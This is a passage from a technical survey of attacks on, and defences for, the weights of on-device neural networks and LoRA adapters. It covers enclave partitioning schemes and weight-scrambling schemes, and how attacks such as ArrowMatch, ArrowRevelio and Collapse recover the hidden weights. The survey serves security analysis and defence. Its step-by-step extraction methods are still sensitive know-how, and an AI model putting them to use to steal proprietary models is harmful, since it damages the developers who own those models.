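Knowing the base shortens the search if the developer has tuned or merged the weights directly. Near 0.1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so only about 66 of the 65,536 possible values lie within 0.002 of the base weight. Qaiss and colleagues found that rounding often gives neighbouring weights the same partial sum, so these candidates are also the hardest to tell apart with a probe. The base only rules out distant values, which a probe could have ruled out anyway.

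An unmerged adapter poses a different problem for the attacker. To calculate XA, the chip adds up 4,096 products for each of 16 results, and the later weights in such long sums are the hardest to recover if the chip keeps the total as a 16-bit number. The graphics card in *Kraken* kept totals as 32-bit numbers, which reduces this problem. Multiplying by B involves sums of only 16 products, but the attacker needs A to calculate the inputs to those sums, so errors in the recovered A carry over to B.

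Merging hides A and B from the probe because the chip multiplies only by the merged weights. In theory, the attacker still doesn't need to read all 16.8 million of them. AB has rank 16, so the 130,816 values in 16 suitable rows and 16 suitable columns determine the rest. But each value of AB is a small difference between a merged weight and a base weight, so even a slight error in reading the merged weight is large relative to that difference. None of these studies tried this attack.

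The inputs to deep layers depend on the earlier adapters, so the attacker has to recover those adapters first or settle for approximate inputs. The attacker can get approximate inputs by running the public base model, but none of these studies measured whether they are good enough for a correlation attack.

None of the experiments described so far recovered a complete LoRA adapter from a physical device. The language-model weights that Horvath and colleagues tested came from the base model. The 9,564 parameters that *BarraCUDA* recovered from a Jetson Nano would be about 7% of the adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and a language model has many such matrices.

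### If the base is secret

These shortcuts don't work when the base model is proprietary, as Apple's is. The thief has no public original to compare with the victim's files or timing, or to subtract from the victim's weights. Horvath and colleagues accept that the thief would then have to recover every weight. A thief can still start a surrogate from another public model, but Wang and colleagues' results with different bases show how much worse the copy may be.

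This protection lasts only while the base stays secret. Huang and Chen point out that attackers could get a proprietary base by posing as developers, and Al Rafi and colleagues consider leaks from inside a company. On a device, the attacker may also be able to copy the base from memory. Anyone who gets the base can use it against every model the company tunes from it, including adapters released later.

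## Does it help to run part of the model in an enclave?

An enclave that contains the whole model lets a software attacker see only the model's answers, but it makes the model slow. Most enclaves run on the main processor, have little memory and can't use an ordinary GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times. In the paper's own tests on a desktop computer, three image classifiers handled between 1.55 and 7.67 pictures a second inside Intel's SGX enclave, and between 103 and 495 on the GPU. Some GPUs now have enclaves, but they are expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of one, Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, when a fast GPU without an enclave cost less than $2,000.

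Many designers therefore partition the model, keeping the part they consider sensitive in the enclave and running the rest on the GPU, where the device's owner can read it. This protects the model only if the exposed part is of little use to a thief.

### Five ways to split a network

Zhang and colleagues sorted ten earlier designs into five groups by what each puts in the enclave. The table shows what each group would put there for a four-layer network: a convolution, a ReLU, a second convolution and a second ReLU. Only the convolutions contain weights. The last column names the design the researchers tested from each group.

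| What the designer shields | In the enclave | On the GPU | Design tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | Convolution 2, ReLU 2 | Convolution 1, ReLU 1 | DarkneTZ (last layer) |
| Shallow layers | Convolution 1, ReLU 1 | Convolution 2, ReLU 2 | Serdab (first four layers) |
| Large weights | Largest weights, both ReLUs | All other weights | Magnitude (largest 1% of weights) |
| Random middle layers | ReLU 1, convolution 2 | Convolution 1, ReLU 2 | SOTER (20% of layers) |
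| Non-linear layers | Both ReLUs | Both convolutions, scrambled | ShadowNet (all ReLUs) |

DarkneTZ puts the last layers in the enclave because it found that they reveal the most about which records were in the training data. Magnitude protects the largest weights because disturbing a few weights can ruin a network, so a thief without the largest ones should have a useless copy. ShadowNet keeps the ReLUs in the enclave because they need little computation and are hard to scramble, while a GPU can compute with scrambled convolutions. SOTER also disguises its exposed layers by multiplying them by a secret number.

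Serdab was designed to hide users' pictures from a cloud server, not to hide a model's weights from the owner of a phone. The pictures need protection because someone who sees the output of the model's early layers may be able to reconstruct them.

### A thief who starts from the public model

Earlier tests of DarkneTZ and Magnitude used attackers who had no pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker one. They attacked five image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19), which they had fine-tuned from public versions on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and UTKFace, a collection of faces.

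The attacker first works out the victim's architecture and downloads a public model that shares it. The attacker then copies every weight the GPU exposes into the public model, so public values remain only where the enclave hides the victim's weights. Finally, the attacker queries the victim and trains this surrogate on the answers, using the Knockoff Nets method.

The victim models returned only labels. To check that this was realistic, the researchers examined 24 popular Android apps covering eight common tasks, and all 24 showed only the label. The attacker could send fewer than one query for every 100 training examples, few enough for a fast device to answer in seconds. For comparison, the researchers also attacked models that ran entirely in the enclave. That attacker had the same public model but no exposed weights.

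The two columns of averages in the table give each surrogate's accuracy divided by the accuracy reached against the fully shielded model, so 1.00 is the best protection an enclave can give. The main results in the 2023 paper cover three of the networks, but Li and colleagues, who extended the study, give averages for all five. The last column gives the surrogate's actual accuracy in one case.

| In the enclave | Average, three networks | Average, five networks | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
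|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 | 4.57 | 95.91% |
| Deep layers (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 | 4.27 | 87.55% |
| Shallow layers (Serdab) | 4.03 | 4.10 | 93.94% |
| Large weights (Magnitude) | 3.91 | 3.85 | 89.92% |
| Random middle layers (SOTER) | 3.76 | 4.20 | 92.61% |
| Non-linear layers (ShadowNet) | 4.28 | 4.56 | 91.58% |
| Private slices (TEESlice) | 1.23 | 1.32 | 31.40% |
| Whole model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19.88% |

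(The averages for ShadowNet are probably too high. The individual results in the two papers average 3.98 and 4.39.)

None of the five older designs protected the model nearly as well as a full enclave. In the ResNet18 case, an attacker could steal a copy with 88% to 94% accuracy from any of them, compared with 96% from the unprotected model. ShadowNet's scrambling added little protection because the attacker could use the public model to recover 95% of the scrambled weights.

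The ratios overstate the damage, partly because the small query budget made the attack on the fully shielded model so weak. That attack reached only 19.88% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%. But the main finding doesn't depend on the ratios, since most of the copies were nearly as good as the victims.

A few combinations did work. When Magnitude protected ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 14.31% accuracy, close to the 12.07% for full shielding. But with the same design and network on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 74.68%, so a developer would have to attack each finished model to find out whether it was safe.

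Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out whether particular pictures had been in the training data, which matters most when the data come from a device's user. Their attack was right 82.75% of the time on an unprotected ResNet18 tuned on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% for guessing. Shielding the last layer, as DarkneTZ does, reduced this only to 81.10%, and SOTER reduced it to 76.31%.

### Why hiding a few layers fails

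All five designs split the model after the developer has tuned it. By then, training on the private data has changed weights throughout the network, so the exposed weights contain much of what the model learned. The thief can also fill in the hidden weights from the public model before sending any queries, since tuning usually changes them only slightly.

Shielding more of the model makes it harder to steal, but soon leaves too little on the GPU to save much time. Zhang and colleagues increased the shielded part until a thief did no better than against a model kept entirely in the enclave. On average, this required keeping 82% of the computation in the enclave when they shielded deep layers, and 91% to 95% with three of the other methods. (ShadowNet has no setting for how much to shield.) If the enclave is 30 times slower than the GPU, moving even the 18% left over in the deep-layer case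 to the GPU reduces the running time by only about 17%.

The share of computation that had to run in the enclave also varied unpredictably. When deep layers of AlexNet were shielded, reaching the required level of protection took 39% for STL10 and UTKFace but 100% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A merged LoRA adapter might be even harder to protect this way, because some of the changes it makes to a weight matrix determine the others. With an adapter of rank 1, every row of changes is a multiple of the same row. If the exposed changes in one row are 2 and 4, and the next row begins with 3, the hidden change beside it must be 6. A thief who subtracts the public base model's weights from the exposed ones could calculate some hidden changes without querying the model. The benchmark did not include this attack.

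### TEESlice: splitting before training

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the GPU should never receive a weight that private data had changed. Their design, TEESlice, therefore separates the model's public and private parts before training begins.

The developer starts with a public network, called the backbone, and freezes its weights. The experiments always used ResNet18 as the backbone. The developer then adds small trainable layers, called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and passes its result to a nearby later layer, which is about 18 times larger than the slice. The developer trains only the slices on the private data.

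At first there are too many slices for the enclave. The training program multiplies each slice's output by a learned number, so a slice whose number is near zero contributes little. The program removes the least important slices, trains the rest further and measures the model's accuracy. If the model keeps at least 99% of the original victim's accuracy, the program removes more slices. Otherwise, it continues training without removing any.

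The finished slices run in the enclave, along with the backbone's ReLUs and other non-linear layers. The GPU does the backbone's convolutions and matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation.

The enclave and the GPU have to exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation, and these could give the slices away. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker who sees enough inputs and outputs of a hidden linear layer can solve equations for its weights. TEESlice therefore adds a random mask r to each value h before the GPU sees it:

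hₑ = (h + r) mod p

where p is a large prime number. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, which makes the masked value look random. The GPU applies its layer g to the masked value, and the enclave removes the effect of the mask:

g(h) = g(hₑ) − g(r)

For example, a layer might multiply its input by 3. If the value is 5 and the mask is 20, the GPU receives 25 and returns 75. The enclave subtracts 3 × 20 = 60 and gets 15, the correct answer. This works only for linear layers, so the ReLUs stay in the enclave.

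An attacker who controls the GPU could also return slightly wrong results and watch how the enclave responds. To detect this, TEESlice picks a random vector s and calculates s̃ = Ws in advance, where W is the layer's weight matrix. During use it checks that

g(h)ᵀs = hᵀs̃

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for repeating the GPU's calculation.

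### Is TEESlice as safe as a full enclave?

Zhang and colleagues say that TEESlice gives the same security as putting the whole model in the enclave, but in 8 of their 12 main cases the surrogate did better against TEESlice than against the fully shielded model. The same happened in 15 of the 20 cases in the five-network version. The largest gap was for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate reached 30.87% against TEESlice and 14.62% against the full enclave. Over the 12 main cases, the surrogates averaged 29.1% against TEESlice and 24.3% against the full enclave.

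Part of this difference is probably noise. The researchers ran the attack on TEESlice with surrogates built from the public backbone, and again with surrogates built from the victim's original architecture. When the victim was a ResNet18, both surrogates were ResNet18s, so the two attacks should have given similar results. They reached 25.63% and 17.33% on CIFAR-10, and 18.33% and 7.78% on CIFAR-100. With so few queries, gaps of 8 to 11 percentage points may mean little.

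A TEESlice model may also be easier to copy, even if the enclave never leaks a weight, because it consists mostly of a frozen public network that the thief has. Experiments with other models have shown that a victim is easier to copy when the thief starts from the same base.

The researchers also varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding (p = 0.81). This is more informative than the test with a tiny budget, but it doesn't prove that no difference exists. The best reason to trust TEESlice is its structure, which the older designs lack. The GPU holds only public weights and receives only masked values, so a software attacker can learn little beyond the model's answers.

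The protection depends on the masks and on the enclave itself. Li and colleagues stress that the enclave must never use a mask twice. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, broke a different design by exploiting its use of masks built from a small fixed set. The TEESlice studies exclude physical attacks and side channels, so their results apply only to a software attacker.

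### What the protection costs

TEESlice ran only about 5% of the computation in the enclave. On the desktop computer it classified 41 to 86 pictures a second, which is fast enough for live video and on average 18 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. It was still much slower than an unprotected model in most cases. A ResNet18, for example, classified 289 pictures a second on the GPU alone and 47 to 65 with TEESlice. Computation on the GPU took only 3% of TEESlice's running time, while the slices took 40% and moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36%.

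These speeds don't include the work of preparing the masks. To remove a mask, the enclave needs g(r), which takes about as much work to calculate as running the layer. The enclave can do this while the device is idle, or the developer can do it on a server and send the results. If preparing the masks for one picture takes as long as running ResNet18 in the enclave, an hour of idle time would cover about 27,600 pictures, or 15 minutes of video at 30 frames a second. TEESlice therefore suits a phone that occasionally checks a face better than a camera that films continuously.

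Accuracy usually fell only slightly. The average loss was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which mostly improved because its replacement backbone was a better network. The worst case was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, a bigger drop than the pruning rule was supposed to allow.

### Choosing which adapters to hide

Like LoRA, TEESlice leaves a base network unchanged and puts everything new into small added parts. Zhang and colleagues suggested combining the two, and Li and colleagues later did so for large language models. The GPU multiplies by the public weight matrix W, and the enclave holds the adapter matrices A and B. Li and colleagues report that this protects the model as well as keeping all of it in the enclave. The developer must not merge the adapter into the base, because the GPU would then hold weights that reveal the adapter.

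The adapters are small, but a language model usually has one or more in every layer. If it has 32 layers, the enclave and the GPU have to exchange data at least 32 times per generated token. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce this traffic by shielding only some of the adapters. It adds random noise to the adapters during training, and a learning program ranks them by how much they matter to a thief. The most sensitive adapters go into the enclave and the rest go to the GPU. AegisGuard also prunes the shielded adapters so they use less memory and exchange less data.

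Wang and colleagues report that a thief's surrogate reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the enclave held the whole model. They also report that the model ran two to three times faster than with earlier partitioning methods and needed a quarter of the enclave memory.

These are the designers' own figures, and AegisGuard gives up the principle that made TEESlice convincing, because the GPU again holds weights trained on private data. Its safety depends on whether the ranking correctly predicts what a thief can use, even with a better attack than the one tested. For instance, StolenLoRA trains a new adapter from the victim model's answers, and exposed adapters could give such an attack a better starting point.

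### Choosing which tensors to hide

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, also select what to hide, but they work with a model that the developer has already finished training. This is convenient for developers who can't retrain their models in the way TEESlice requires. TensorShield selects individual tensors, the tables of weights inside the layers, and gives each one a score:

score = average of (∂L/∂w · Δw) × (1 − cos(f_v, f_p))

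The first factor measures how much a typical weight in the tensor helped to reduce the training loss L, where Δw is the weight's latest change. The second is one minus the cosine similarity between two heat maps, f_v for the victim and f_p for the public model, which show the parts of a picture that most influence each model at that tensor. If the maps are alike, the thief can get much the same ability from the public model, so the tensor is less worth hiding. If two tensors have the same first factor but cosines of 0.95 and 0.30, their second factors are 0.05 and 0.70, so the second tensor scores 14 times as high.

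TensorShield then simulates a theft, protecting the highest-scoring tensors first and adding more until the thief's copy is at most one percentage point better than a copy of a fully shielded model. Fully training a copy for each attempt would take too long, so it measures how quickly the copy's loss falls at the start of training. It runs each protected tensor in the enclave or scrambles it for the GPU, whichever is faster on that device. It masks only the intermediate results that would help someone infer what was in the training data.

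In one test with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield protected the model by hiding about 8% of the weights, while shielding the four deepest layers failed even though it hid more than 85%. Across four networks and four image datasets, the attacker's surrogate model was on average 1.03 times as accurate against TensorShield as it was when the whole model ran in the enclave.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because TensorShield chooses which tensors to protect by simulating almost the same attack that Sun and colleagues use to test it. The selection stops only when the simulated attack fails, so the test attack should fail too. Both attacks use Knockoff Nets and limit queries to 1% of the training data. An attacker with far more queries could still start from the exposed 92% of the tuned weights, and the published tests don't show how much that would help.

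The speed measurements are useful because they come from small devices instead of a desktop computer. On the HiKey 960, a development board with a phone processor, TensorShield ran on average 4.3 times as fast as a system that kept the whole model in the enclave. But the advantage depended heavily on picture size. The table gives ResNet18's time per picture. GroupCover is a design that scrambles all the convolutions and runs them on the GPU.

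| Pictures | Whole model in the enclave | GroupCover | TensorShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.30 seconds | 0.93 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| STL10 (128 × 128) | 1.37 seconds | 1.08 seconds | 0.63 seconds |
| Tiny-ImageNet (224 × 224) | 3.82 seconds | Out of memory | 0.86 seconds |

With the smallest images, running the whole model in the enclave was three times as fast as GroupCover. Masking the data takes time, and a phone's GPU has a much smaller speed advantage over its main processor than a desktop GPU has, so the 50-fold slowdown is a poor guide to performance on phones. If a small model runs fast enough inside the enclave, the developer can keep all of it there and avoid the risk of splitting it.

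### What happens to a proprietary base

TEESlice protects what the developer added by tuning but leaves the backbone unprotected on the GPU. This does no harm if anyone can download the backbone. If a company has spent millions on its own backbone, such as Apple's, the design would expose it to every customer. AegisGuard has the same limitation because it protects only adapters. TensorShield doesn't require a particular kind of backbone, but it exposes most of the weights and treats a tensor as less important if it resembles one in the public model. TensorShield assumes throughout that the thief already has that public model.

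*LoREnc* (2026) aims to protect both the base weights and the adapters by encrypting parts of each, though it too excludes physical side channels. Treating the whole base as the private part of a TEESlice model would not work, because nearly all the computation would move back into the enclave.

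## Does scrambling the weights outside the enclave protect them?

A partitioned model exposes whatever weights the GPU uses. To avoid this, a designer can scramble the large weight matrices before the GPU receives them and keep the key in the enclave. The enclave also runs the small non-linear steps between the matrices. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Game of Arrows* that multiplying by weight matrices makes up about 66% of a language model's computation, so the GPU can still do most of it.

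The attacks on these designs need only software. The attacker records everything the enclave sends to the GPU, but follows the normal procedure and can't see into the enclave.

### Why the mask can't be fully random

Let X be a layer's input, with one row per token, and W its secret weight matrix. The enclave releases a scrambled matrix W̃, the GPU calculates P = XW̃, and the enclave turns P into the true result, XW. This saves time only if the correction takes much less work than multiplying X by W.

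The safest method would be to add an independent random number to every weight:

W̃ = W + R

The GPU then returns XW + XR, and the enclave has to subtract XR. But R is as large as W and has no pattern, so calculating XR takes the enclave as long as calculating XW would, and using the GPU saves no time.

TEESlice can use fully random masks because it hides the layer's inputs, which lets the enclave prepare the correction in advance. Here the masks hide the weights, so the correction depends on the input X, which the enclave doesn't know until someone uses the model.

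Designers therefore scramble the weights in patterns that take little computation to correct. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published designs rely on four operations. The table compares these operations with the fully random mask for a 768 × 768 matrix and an input of 768 tokens.

| Operation | The GPU receives | The enclave calculates | Multiplications or divisions in the enclave | Designs |
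|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random mask | W + R | P − XR | 453 million | None |
| Column permutation | WΠ | PΠ⁻¹ | 0 | TransLinkGuard, CoreGuard |
| Column scaling | WD | PD⁻¹ | 0.6 million | TSQP, SOTER |
| Sparse mask | W + S | P − XS | 4.5 million | Magnitude, NNSplitter |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | P − (XA)Bᵀ | 1.2 million | LoRO |

Each column of W contains the weights for one of the layer's outputs. The permutation matrix Π puts the columns in a secret order, and the diagonal matrix D multiplies each column by its own secret number. The sparse mask S is almost all zeros (the table assumes that 1% of its entries are nonzero). A low-rank mask changes every weight, but it is the product of two thin matrices, like a LoRA adapter, which the enclave can apply one after the other. The table assumes rank 1.

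TransLinkGuard uses a different column order for each layer, while CoreGuard uses the same order throughout. TSQP is for models that store weights as small whole numbers and multiply them by a scale factor. It keeps the scale factor secret and trains the model to look less like its public base. ArrowCloak combines permutation, scaling and a low-rank mask.

### What shuffling and scaling leave visible

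Suppose a layer's secret columns are (3, 4) and (1, 0). The enclave swaps them, doubles one and halves the other, so the GPU receives (2, 0) and (1.5, 2). The developer tuned the model from a public base whose columns are (2.9, 4.1) and (1, 0.1). The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means that two columns point the same way, whatever their lengths.

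| Released column | Similarity to base column (2.9, 4.1) | Similarity to base column (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.577 | 0.995 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.9996 | 0.677 |

Each released column clearly matches one base column, which reveals the secret order. The attacker can then estimate the scaling by comparing the columns' lengths. The released column (1.5, 2) has length 2.5 and its base column has length 5.02, so the attacker multiplies the released column by 2.01 and gets (3.01, 4.02). This is closer to the victim's (3, 4) than the base column was, so the attacker has recovered some of what the tuning changed.

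Matching is easier in real models because unrelated columns with hundreds of entries are usually almost at right angles. Wang and colleagues found that the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between a tuned column and its own base column was 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.80 for the next closest base column.

A sparse mask doesn't prevent matching either, because altering a few entries in a long column barely changes its direction. A low-rank mask can change the direction of every column, so defeating it requires a different attack.

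### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

ArrowMatch, an attack by Wang and colleagues, exploits this weakness. It matches the columns, estimates their lengths and then trains the copy on the victim's answers, using less than 1% as much data as the owner had. They tested it on the language models BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL and the image classifier ViT-Base, with four text datasets and three image datasets. They ran it against the defences SOTER, ShadowNet (whose scrambling had already failed in earlier tests), TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo.

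On average, ArrowMatch's copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without the scrambled weights. Copies of an unprotected model were 1.70 times as accurate as the same baseline, so the scrambling gave almost no protection. TSQP's special training didn't protect it, because a tuned model has to stay close to its base model to keep the abilities it inherited.

Wang and colleagues then designed ArrowCloak to hide the directions. It adds a multiple of one secret vector v to every column before shuffling them:

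w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where wᵢ is a column of the victim's weights and pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers. The enclave needs only one extra product, Xv, to correct the result. On a computer with Intel's SGX enclave, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as a model kept entirely in the enclave. Wang and colleagues report that it left ArrowMatch only about 10% ahead of an attack on a fully shielded model.

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also attacks earlier designs and proposes a low-rank mask as the remedy. It reports that the thief's copy reached 0.94 times the reference accuracy (presumably that of a black-box attack) against LoRO, and at least 3.37 times against earlier designs. It also reports an average delay of 1.49 times for LoRO, compared with 112 times for running everything in the enclave.

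### How ArrowCloak fell

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) by exploiting its use of the same vector v for every column in a matrix.

Suppose two victim columns are (3, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 2), and v is (0, 0, 1). The enclave adds 50 times v to the first column and subtracts 30 times v from the second, giving (3, 4, 51) and (1, 0, −28). Both now point almost along the third axis, so ArrowMatch fails. But the attacker can see that the columns differ mostly along that axis and can drop the third coordinate. That leaves (3, 4) and (1, 0), which are as easy to match as before.

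In a real matrix, v can point in any direction. The attacker finds it with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that ranks directions by how strongly a matrix's columns extend along them. ArrowCloak's mask stands out because v is a weighted sum of many columns and is usually much longer than any one of them. Liu and colleagues measured this in three models, and the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees off.

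The ArrowRevelio attack removes that direction from both the released weights and the public base, then finds the best one-to-one matching between all their columns. It then estimates how much each column was scaled and masked. The attack needs no queries or training data, and took 11.5 seconds for BERT-base.

| Victim and task | Victim's score | Copy's score | Same output as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
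| ViT-B/16, 100 kinds of object | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, positive or negative reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, the same reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining growths in medical images | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

(The scores are accuracies except in the last row, where they measure overlap with the correct outline.)

Liu and colleagues also attacked two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 that developers had tuned with LoRA. They matched every column to two decimal places, but the copies' pictures differed visibly from the victims' in detail. They didn't compare the public model's pictures with the victims', so it is unclear how much of the tuning the copies reproduced.

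### A security proof that pointed the wrong way

Wang and colleagues had also argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. In LWE, an attacker knows A and b in

b = As + e (mod q)

and has to find the secret s. A is a random matrix and e contains small random errors. ArrowCloak's equations can take a similar form. The public base equals the released weights times a secret unscrambling matrix, plus the small changes made by tuning, which play the part of the errors.

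ArrowCloak's resemblance to LWE doesn't make it secure. Some polynomial equations are very hard to solve, but 2x = 6 is easy. Liu and colleagues point out that a proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. LWE also requires the matrix A to be random and the errors to be independent of it, but in ArrowCloak the released weights and the tuning changes both depend on the victim's weights. The published conversion to whole numbers doesn't preserve the equation either.

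Wang and colleagues had checked that the tuning changes followed a bell curve and were large enough. In BERT, all 73 protected layers passed both checks, but ArrowRevelio still matched every column.

### Can a larger mask repair it?

A designer could mask the columns with many secret vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this with BERT-base on a review-sorting task. The last column of the table compares the work of removing the mask with that of doing all the protected matrix multiplications in the enclave.

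| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Same answer as victim | Enclave's extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But at that rank, the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. The figures for lower ranks may also overstate the protection, because ArrowRevelio doesn't train the copy. A thief who has matched almost every column could then train the copy on the victim's answers to repair the rest, as ArrowMatch does.

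*SLIM*, a newer proposal by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same trade-off across the field, where schemes are either slow or insecure.

### Collapse: an attack on all four operations

One might hope that combining the operations in a cleverer way would work. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that every affordable combination has the form

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where L is a low-rank mask. Shuffling twice is the same as shuffling once in some other order, and scaling twice is the same as scaling once by different numbers. Scaling or shuffling a low-rank mask leaves it low-rank. Adding more rounds of the same operations therefore produces nothing new.

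Their attack, Collapse, works on this general form. It uses several scrambled versions of the same matrix, which the attacker collects as the enclave changes its keys. In the main tests the sparse mask stayed the same while the other keys changed.

The attack has to work out which columns in one version correspond to which in another. To do this, it takes k columns from each version and calculates their rank, which is the number of independent directions they contain. If both sets come from the same k victim columns, the rank is

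k + 2r

because each version adds a mask of rank r. If s of the columns differ, the rank rises to k + s + 2r. With 32 columns from each version and masks of rank 2, a perfect match gives 36, while ten mismatched columns give 46. The attacker swaps columns until the rank falls to 36, then uses the same test to pair individual columns.

The attacker next finds the masks by comparing different groups of columns from the same two versions. The groups contain different victim columns, so they share only the masks' directions. Four matched versions are enough to remove the masks completely.

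The remaining matrix has shuffled columns of unknown length and a few altered entries. The attacker matches its columns to those of the public base model and replaces the entries that look most out of place with the base model's values. Training on labelled data, at most 1% of the original training set, then corrects much of the remaining error.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ViT-Base, BERT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the accuracy of the copies. "Base only" means the attacker had the public base and the same labelled data but no scrambled weights. The last column is for a new defence that Zhou and colleagues propose.

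| Model and dataset | Base only | ArrowCloak | All four operations | Unprotected | Extended scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 89.82% | 90.62% | 90.44% | 53.40% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 83.59% | 83.69% | 84.67% | 35.86% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20% | 92.58% | 93.36% | 93.16% | 59.97% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41% | 83.40% | 83.40% | 84.38% | 66.99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11% | 91.60% | 89.84% | 91.99% | 70.75% |
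| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 94.14% | 92.38% | 94.14% | 66.94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 88.48% | 89.28% | 91.41% | 74.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58% | 92.97% | 92.26% | 93.75% | 67.48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53% | 96.09% | 94.86% | 96.68% | 63.96% |

(MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and SST-2 whether a review is positive.)

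The other designs did no better. Over ten tests, including one of BERT-Base on QNLI, the copies averaged 90.59% against TransLinkGuard, 90.53% against TSQP and 90.63% against LoRO. Unprotected models scored 91.11%, and the public base alone scored 62.51%. Zhou and colleagues ran each test only once, but the copies' lead of about 28 percentage points over the public base is unlikely to be chance.

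The tests covered each design's mathematical operation on the weights, not the complete published system. A system could include other protections, but they would have to work even after the attacker had recovered usable weights.

### Mixing the columns

To stop Collapse, Zhou and colleagues propose releasing mixtures of columns instead of altered copies of single ones. In the earlier example, the secret columns were (3, 4) and (1, 0). The enclave could release their sum, (4, 4), along with twice the first plus three times the second, (9, 8). Both mixtures are closer in direction to the base column (2.9, 4.1) than to (1, 0.1), so matching by direction fails. The enclave can still undo the mixing with little computation. For example, 3 × (4, 4) − (9, 8) gives back (3, 4).

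The extended scheme mixes the rows as well:

X̃ = XM₁  W̃ = M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂

M₁ and M₂ are mostly zeros, and so are their inverses, so the correction takes little computation. The GPU multiplies X̃ by W̃, which cancels M₁. The enclave then undoes M₂ and subtracts the effects of the masks.

Against this scheme, Collapse's copies averaged 62.23% over the nine tests in the table, almost the same as the 62.40% from the public base alone. Results varied widely between tests. On SST-2, the scrambled weights of the smaller Qwen model raised the copy's accuracy from 51.17% to 66.94%. For ViT-Base, the attack scored 15 points lower than the base alone, but a thief would then ignore the scrambled weights and use the base. Taking the better result for each test gives an average of 65.6%. Some of the gain over the base may be chance, because each test was run only once.

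The comparison with the public base is also a weak standard, because copies built from that base reached only 51% to 70% accuracy on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%. A thief who owns the device can collect many more answers, and the study doesn't show whether the scrambled weights would then help the thief.

More importantly, Zhou and colleagues tested the extended scheme only against the existing form of Collapse, which is designed for released columns that each come from a single victim column. They didn't adapt the attack to the new defence, and they say they don't claim universal security. ArrowCloak also looked secure until someone designed an attack for it. An adapted attack might look for pairs of base columns whose mixtures resemble a released column. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs, so a computer could try them all. The mixed rows and the low-rank mask would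 make the search harder, but nobody has shown that they would make it impractical.

GroupCover, an older design, mixes larger groups of columns, which gives the enclave more work. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the public base would help an attacker there too, because GroupCover groups columns that are close together, and the base's columns show which ones those are.

In a prototype, the extended scheme took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-Base, about as long as ArrowCloak's 923. Of those 903 milliseconds, the GPU's calculations took only about 5, while the enclave's corrections took 447 and moving data took 312. Zhou and colleagues don't compare these times with running the block entirely in the enclave, so they don't show how much time the scrambling saves.

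### Do new keys help?

ArrowCloak, LoRO and SOTER change their keys from time to time so that an attacker can't collect many observations under one key. But the secret weights stay the same, so every change gives the attacker another view of them. With two low-rank masks, for example,

(W + L₁) − (W + L₂) = L₁ − L₂

The weights cancel out, leaving only the masks and revealing their directions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can make a model easier to steal. They also outline an attack for the case where the sparse mask changes too, but give no experimental results for it.

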